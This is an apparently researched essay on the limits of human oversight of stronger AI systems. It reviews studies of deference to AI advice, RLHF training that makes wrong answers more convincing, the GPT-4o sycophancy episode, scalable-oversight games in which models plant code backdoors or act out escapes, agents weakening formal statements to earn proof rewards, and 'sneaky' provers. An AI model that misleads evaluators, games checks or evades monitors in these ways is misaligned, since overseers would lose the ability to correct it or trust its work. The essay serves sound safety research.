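An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives 1,000 answers and makes 100 mistakes, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Its overseer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45 in all. Suppose training then removes mistakes in proportion to how often the overseer catches them, leaving 10 obvious and 45 subtle ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%. But the overseer, who is as careful as before, now catches 8 of the obvious mistakes and 4 or 5 of the subtle ones, or 23% of the total, down from 45%. In the model of overriding, d falls while the threshold for d/f rises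 from 9 to about 17.

The model in this example isn't trying to deceive anyone. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons says deception was long a theoretical concern about future AI, and asks how it could arise in systems already in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an obvious place to look, since developers use it to train assistants such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows a related effect in a real product. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". According to a course lecture by Lambert, the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during training. The results looked good in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Expert testers said the model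 felt off, so the fault was detectable, but user approval was a poor way to detect it.

Approval still rewards truth whenever overseers can recognise it, and giving a true answer is often the easiest way to convince someone. Christiano has suggested that fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes the easier option if the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics who point out holes. That seems plausible for many kinds of work, and it makes the premise a matter of degree. It offers little reassurance about ordinary chat, where evaluations are mostly short and there are no critics. Developers can also avoid the problem where a program can check the answer, as with much of mathematics.

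### If the assistant were honest

Suppose an assistant always reported everything it knew that mattered to the overseer's decision. The overseer could ask whether an answer had any serious flaws and believe the reply without understanding the subject. A larger capability gap would help, because the assistant would know about more flaws. It could still make honest mistakes, but if it was accurate enough for the task, chat would be sufficient.

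This is probably the most important objection to the argument, because if it holds, overseers may not need to check claims at all. But they cannot establish the assistant's honesty by talking to it, so they need other evidence. An honest assistant and a dishonest one would both say yes if asked whether they were being honest. A record of true answers helps only up to a point, because a human simulator also answers correctly wherever people know the truth.

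In 2022, Leike described early evidence from OpenAI, which had compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it mentioned when asked to criticise them. A large difference would have meant that the model was leaving out many flaws it could detect. The difference was surprisingly small, and researchers struggled to construct a clean example of a model withholding information it had. Leike was encouraged by this but worried that the difference did not shrink in larger models. Those models were also far weaker than current ones, and people could judge most of their work.

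*Sam Marks's Shortform* mentions a series of recent papers on training models to report honestly on themselves. Researchers still need some way to tell which reports are honest, or a reason to expect that honesty learned on checkable questions will carry over to others. Leike also mentions a method that might read a model's beliefs directly from its internal activity. If such a method proved reliable, an overseer could use it to justify trusting what the assistant says in chat. The oversight would then come from the method, and chat would be a convenient way to get the results.

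### Proposals that only look good

The dispute matters most for a plan to let AI systems do much of the research on alignment. Leike proposed building a model just capable and trustworthy enough to help with this research, while people focus on evaluating its work. The plan requires that evaluating research be easier than doing it. Leike's evidence includes peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

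That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they share blind spots. Another of Leike's arguments is harder to dismiss. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, so human research would face the same difficulty.

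Wentworth objected to the plan in an online discussion, arguing that selecting proposals because they look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all possible ten-page documents that would look to the reviewer like good proposals, only some would be good. Being good is a complicated extra condition, and Wentworth argued that such a condition shrinks a very large set exponentially. Documents that only look good should therefore vastly outnumber those that are good.

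Another participant illustrated the scale with made-up numbers, in which 2²⁰⁰ texts of a certain length look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that chose at random among the promising texts would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Five years of study by a leading researcher might cut the number of promising texts to 2¹⁵⁰, but they would still outnumber the correct ones by about a million billion to one.

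Christiano answered that the same counting argument applies to proposals written by people, where the conclusion that almost everything persuasive is bad seems only partly true. The argument also implies that a better evaluator makes no difference until the evaluator is nearly perfect, which Christiano thought obviously wrong. Wentworth replied that people have some access to the thinking behind their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI's thinking might be so different that faking a line of reasoning people can follow would be easier than actually using one.

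The chance that an accepted proposal is good depends largely on how often the assistant's proposals are good and how often reviewers accept flawed ones. Counting possible documents is little help in estimating these rates, because no author picks a document at random. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's proposals are good, and that reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the flawed ones. Two-thirds of the accepted proposals are then good. If training on approval raises that 5% to 50%, the share falls to one-sixth. Wentworth's concern is therefore strongest when developers train or select heavily on reviewers' approval, and weaker when an assistant mostly imitates careful human research.

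Reviewers can also reach a wrong conclusion without misjudging any single proposal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. If all ten relied on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 10%. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiment and theory led them to abandon the idea. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

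Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He suggests automating empirical research first, because people can evaluate it more easily than conceptual research, and using the results to help automate the rest safely. This reduces the problem but does not avoid it, because empirical work also involves judgements that are hard to check. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does, and a reviewer may see only the agent's summary.

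## How overseers behave when they cannot check

Overseers who cannot check an assistant's answers can adopt them, ignore them or look for evidence elsewhere. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues pooled, people often ignored good advice, but they had already made their own judgements and could keep them. In most experiments on questions that people find hard to judge at all, participants defer to the advice, even when they have time to do research.

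### Twenty minutes of research

In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants had nothing to check the assistant against. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and let them use the internet. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. They first gave a probability for each option, then revised it after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final probability. They knew the AI was usually but not always correct. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

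About half the participants also received six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4's first two suggestions were to look up what each word means, which a participant could do with a dictionary. A layperson would find it much harder to work out whether a court would admit a particular piece of hearsay.

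The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75%. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions would steer a layperson towards the right answer. Each question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants could not tell which suggestions were useful. In the first of two waves, people with suggestions did slightly worse than people without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each right answer.

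Participants who spent the full 20 minutes on every question did 16 hours of research, but on average they scored no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it. Since participants were about as accurate as GPT-4, they must have rejected about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 among people who had read GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but deference to GPT-4 would produce this pattern, because anyone who accepts all its answers scores 75%. If deference is the cause,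 seeing GPT-4's answers raised the scores of the weakest researchers but lowered those of the best.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research. This happened whether the answer was right or wrong, though the odds they gave it grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. In comments that help explain the rise, many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote, about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer, saying the AI was usually right.

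Finding nothing wrong can be a good reason to trust an answer more. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become about 80% confident, because their odds rise from 3 to 3 × 0.95/0.70 ≈ 4.1. Sometimes the answer will be wrong anyway. But if they do find a contradiction, their odds should fall to 3 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.5, or 33% confidence. Averaged over all the wrong answers, the natural logarithm of the odds changes by

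0.7 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ −0.32.

If the researcher weighs the evidence correctly, the average change is never positive, whatever the two rates are, but it was positive among Recchia's participants. Some of them may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and corrected this later, but the more natural reading is that they gave too much weight to whatever seemed to support the answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

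They add that the bias could set in before an overseer has seen any answer. An overseer assessing whether a powerful model is safe can guess that the model will say it is. If the model has been right about nearly everything else, the overseer may be inclined to believe it before checking.

### Right suggestions and wrong ones

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge or the ability to find facts, some tested comprehension of long texts, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most common answer. More than 400 people recruited online also answered the questions. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long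 as they did not rely on AI alone.

The researchers dropped one source on which the model was almost perfect, tuned their methods on some of the remaining questions, and tested them on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these, while the majority answer among the people was right on 49.9%.

Software then chose between the person's answer and the model's on each question, based on how confident each was. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, which is about four extra right answers in 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The people hadn't seen the model's answers, so this result is not evidence about deference. Like the attempts by Shi and colleagues, it shows how hard it is to find the questions on which people know better. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly would have given about 78%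 right answers. But the model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour its confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

To see how people use advice, the researchers took the questions the model was least confident about and showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On these 122 questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

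| | People without suggestions | People with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions that the model got right, and the smaller rise on the other 76 could easily be chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct, while those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. The model was wrong on most of the 122 questions, so an overseer had more to contribute here than almost anywhere else in the study, but participants still went along with most of its mistakes.

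Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. They did harm when they offered a shortcut on tedious questions that a careful person could have worked through alone. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

People noticed some things that the model missed. In one set of transcripts, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to manipulate the user, and the majority of people did slightly better than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). They caught assistants that steered a conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. People lost this advantage under another form of help, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, people answered those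 where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined the results. The final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour in this test. The smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Recchia and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. This pattern would be expected if people need to know a subject well to tell good advice from bad. It is discouraging for oversight of AI models that are more capable than the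 people checking them.

However, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on decisions but did better than either alone at creating content, where people can keep the good parts of a draft and change the rest.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The way developers train a model may also make its mistakes harder for overseers to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small models with seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

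The rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models trained on people's ratings, one specific to the task and one based on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they had seen that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The models had barely become more accurate, but people accepted their answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

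| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as careful after training as before. They used all of their three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer, where it had previously contradicted itself. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on the tests they wrote, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and people were misled far less often.

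In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reporting major bugs in the code. They argued that the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit, which might explain much of the effect. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, but they think the bugs alone are serious enough to undermine the original conclusions.

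The original numbers deserve little weight. Chandna and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much from the experiment about standard training on annotators' feedback, which they distinguish from training on users' feedback. The programming reward still illustrates a danger, whatever the exact size of the effect. If developers reward a model only for passing two simple tests, it has no incentive to get the hard cases right, and an overseer who runs only simple tests will not notice when it gets them wrong. Shallow, predictable checks are therefore risky, but this example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading answers.

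### Skill at persuasion

AI models can be persuasive when they try. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

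These experiments bear only indirectly on oversight, because they measured how far people moved in the direction the persuader wanted. An overseer has to accept true claims and reject false ones. A persuasive assistant makes this easier if it is mainly better at getting people to accept the truth, and harder if its skill helps false claims more than true ones. Counting donations cannot distinguish these cases. Also, an assistant answering a medical question is not usually trying to persuade the user, although training on approval may push it in that direction.

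The AI's advantage in persuasion probably came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. If an assistant makes 20 factual claims in the time it takes an overseer to look up one, the overseer has to slow the conversation down or take the other 19 on trust, whether or not they are true.

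### When the adviser gets stronger

Most of these experiments gave people a single assistant, so they do not show what happens to the same overseer as the gap in ability widens. Khan and colleagues (2024) compared advisers of different strengths, including in a set-up called *consultancy*. In consultancy, a model argues for one answer, which is right only half the time, and a judge decides whether to believe it. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

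More agreement would not lower accuracy by itself. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. When the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

When half the answers are right, accuracy stays the same if the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rise by the same amount. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls only if the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rises by more than its acceptance of right ones. For example, a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones is accurate 70% of the time. If a stronger consultant raises these figures to 90% and 70%, agreement rises from 60% to 80% and accuracy falls to 60%.

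With an ordinary assistant, the same change could look like progress. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the second judge ends up with the right answer more often than the first (87% of cases, compared with 79%) but catches only 30% of the assistant's errors, compared with 60% for the first. Consultancy makes this loss visible because it forces the model to be wrong half the time. This makes it a better test of whether judges can catch errors than of how useful the advice would be in practice.

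### Oversight as a game between models

Measuring oversight across a range of capability gaps would take a great many human participants, so *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used language models as both the overseer and the system being overseen. The results describe models of that time, and people may respond differently to argument and deception.

They treated oversight as a contest and rated each side with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

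1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model also had a general score, taken from a public site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues assumed that extra general ability makes no difference in a game until a model is capable enough to play it. Further ability then improves its play at a steady rate, until the model plays as well as the game allows. The rate can differ between the two sides, and a general gap of 400 points can therefore mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. If each general point adds half a point in the game for both sides, and the sides are evenly matched when their general scores are equal, an overseer 400 general points behind is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

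The researchers tested four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer hidden among them before the killer eliminates too many of them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story that another model narrates.

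| Game | As the overseer became more capable | As the opponent became more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Much better | Somewhat better | 13.5% |
| Debate | Better | About the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slightly better | Much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Better | About the same | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. All four are estimates from fitted curves, and they generally fall further as the gap grows.

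These figures are estimates for *nested oversight*, not for a single contest at that gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller raises the chance of success at each one but requires more steps.

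In the simplest case, a general point is worth one game point to both sides. Suppose the overseer has an advantage of s points when both sides are equally capable, and must cross a total gap of D in n equal steps. The chance that all the steps succeed is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − s)/400))]^n.

Suppose the overseer is 1,000 points weaker in general (D = 1,000) but has a 400-point advantage in the game (s = 400). If it tries to cover the gap in one step, it is 600 points behind and succeeds about 3% of the time. If it takes five steps, each opponent is 200 points stronger in general, so the 400-point advantage puts the overseer 200 points ahead in the game. It then wins each step 76% of the time and all five about 25% of the time. A sixth step would slightly lower the overall success rate. Without the initial advantage (s = 0), one step is best. At a gap of 400 points, for example, one step succeeds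 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore works best in games that already favour the overseer. The 400-point figures in the table are for whichever number of steps gave the best result.

The curves show that a wider gap can do harm in different ways. In Debate, more capable debaters were no harder to judge, and more capable judges did better. Recchia and colleagues point out, however, that the questions did not get harder as the models improved. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often, but the flaws they planted were no harder to spot. Weaker models often failed to plant a working flaw.

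Engels and colleagues note other limits. The models behaved deceptively because they were instructed to, and acting out an escape is different from escaping. The calculation for nested oversight also treats the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail.

### Models that check other models

A study from March 2026 suggests that, on some tasks, the gap between two models matters less than whether they make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprised a second model was by the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. If the second model gives the pieces of the answer probabilities p₁ to p_T, its surprise is

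exp(−(1/T) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_T)).

For an answer of one piece, the score is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that answer. An answer it considers 50% likely scores 2, and one it considers 1% likely scores 100. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong, which can help when the first model is confidently mistaken.

This signal averaged 0.73 on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, on the scale that Tan and colleagues used for their detector, where guessing scores 0.5. The score barely depended on how much more accurate the second model was (a correlation of about 0.1). One of the best results, 0.90, came from two models of similar size made by different organisations. Models from different families probably make different confident mistakes, so one can assign a low probability to the other's errors without being much better overall.

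On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, the second model's lead did matter. The correlation was 0.63, and the signal scored 0.78 for pairs that differed widely in accuracy but only 0.59 for pairs that differed little. Here the second model has to know something the first does not, and models of similar ability may lack the same facts. On school-level mathematics problems, there was no clear trend.

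Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right worked much less well. On MMLU, this scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Another method was to have the second model answer the question itself and compare the two answers. On MMLU, this did about as well as measuring the model's surprise, and on mathematics it did far better (0.90 against 0.62). But it requires a model that can solve the problem, which an overseer typically lacks.

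In all of these pairs, the second model, which does the checking, was at least as accurate as the first. The "gap" in this study is therefore the checker's lead over the model it checks, whereas a human overseeing a stronger assistant is less capable than the assistant. Gorbett and Jana did not test that case, but one result suggests caution. When the second model was only one percentage point more accurate on TriviaQA, the signal scored 0.42, which means that more often than not it rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

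## How far chat can be improved without a fixed protocol

Overseers may be able to keep chat if the assistant's answers become easier to check. An assistant could show its evidence without its verdict, or write its answer in a form that a program can check. Developers could also train models to give answers that people find easy to check.

### Evidence without a verdict

People who see an assistant's conclusion tend to adopt it, even when they have time to check it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested what happens when the assistant leaves out its conclusion. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

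The assistant was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and took its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

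The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online averaged 75.1%, and combining their votes raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the combined vote was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the assistant decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested which kind of help worked best on the 280 hard sentences by comparing ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output.

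| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures.) Seeing the assistant's verdict and reasoning helped people a lot when the assistant was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made people perform significantly worse when the assistant was wrong. The harm occurred even though participants had read several warnings that the output could mislead them. Offering another group double pay for accurate work did not reduce the harm, so carelessness is probably not the main cause.

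In the earlier model of overriding, an overseer's skill is how much more suspicious they are of wrong answers than of right ones. This gap was about 0.85 standard deviations for unaided people, 0.95 for people who saw the verdicts and reasoning, and 1.2 for people who saw only the quoted evidence. The quotations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the verdicts mostly made them more willing to agree.

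The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine forms with the unaided group. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. In a later round, when unaided people had improved with practice to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, evidence no longer helped significantly on the hard ones. Showing people the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

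Before that, Jain and colleagues had combined the votes of people who saw the evidence with the assistant's confident verdicts, which gave 91.3% accuracy overall. About 168 errors remained, roughly 125 of them in sentences that no person judged because the assistant was confident. The assistant counted as confident when it gave the same answer repeatedly, and Tan and colleagues found that this kind of check misses errors a model makes every time.

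People were also already more accurate than the assistant on the hard sentences. When they judged every sentence, the assistant's help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the assistant alone. The study is therefore of little use for predicting how chat assistance would work for an overseer who is far less capable than the assistant. Evidence of this kind is useful when the answer is in a document that the overseer can read and understand, but the overseer can't tell from it whether the assistant left out contradicting documents.

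### Proofs that a program can check

A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether a proof follows from given definitions and axioms. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq, and the checker accepts each step only if a fixed set of rules allows it. It rejects any proof with a gap or an invented step, however convincing the argument sounds. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a language model therefore does no harm if it makes up nonsense along the way, because it just has to try again. The core of the checker is small, so people can examine it closely.

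Proofs that a computer can check can take people far less work to verify. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Claude and that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who did not yet understand the proof but thought an argument good enough for the computer would very probably satisfy him too.

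An overseer can therefore accept a result without following the argument for it. They still have to know what the result is, so they need to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have long agreed on what it means.

Software rarely has such a statement ready, so a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, used existing tests instead. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries' developers already used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than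 580,000 years to try them all.

Claude turned the fuzz tests into formal statements about the compiled programs and wrote proofs of them, which Rocq checked. The proofs show that 239 test programs will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

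The attempt also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions safe.

These proofs can show that something is absent, which is otherwise very hard to check. But they cover only the property stated, so a library proven never to crash could still return wrong results. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux, in which each program runs as a single thread.

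### Deciding whether the right thing was proved

A correct proof is little use if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Mistakes can be much harder to see. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim was provable and the checker would correctly accept a proof of it.

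Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. The problem with training on approval recurs here, because the agent may be able to mislead a person about what was proved even though it can't get an invalid proof past Lean.

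An overseer who can't read Lean could ask the assistant whether the formal statement means what they want, but they couldn't check the answer. They would still be better off than before, because a second expert could review a page of definitions much faster than millions of lines of proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) notes that proofs need no outside review but definitions and models do. Keles praises the decision to prove facts about compiled programs, because then nobody has to trust the compiler or a model of the programming language. The models of the machine and of Linux still need validation.

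Models can help work out what a program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. It found all 21 when researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a specification helps, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke. Using code review instead, the model found 11 without being given the rules, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

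Even a careful project can leave a gap between its statements and its software. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements to compare them.

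Much software also has no agreed statement to prove. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which has no formula for correctness. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

### Training models to be easy to check

Most answers in a chat are ordinary prose, which proof checkers can't verify. Developers could instead train a model to write prose that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call this property *legibility* in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A solution is legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer.

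In one experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers to school-level mathematics problems became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. This is why models might also need to be trained to write solutions that people can check.

The researchers, then at OpenAI, turned the task into a *prover–verifier game*. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct. Before each problem, the prover is told to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should convince the verifier, with a correct solution when helpful and a wrong one when sneaky.

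Each round has two stages. First, the researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds. Then they train the prover against that verifier. Let s be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

s if s > 0 and the solution suits the role,

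−s if s > 0 and it does not,

−1 if s ≤ 0.

For example, if a correct solution scores 0.5 above average, a helpful prover gains 0.5 and a sneaky one loses 0.5. In the next round, the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's latest misleading solutions.

Unlike in training on approval, the reward here also depends on whether the answer is right, and the verifier keeps learning. A fixed judge is much easier to exploit. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores rose while real quality fell by 90%. Updating the judge with real results for a tenth of the outputs kept quality six times as high.

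Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with 45 seconds per solution became better at checking its work. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's. People also found the sneaky prover's later mistakes harder to spot, though this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

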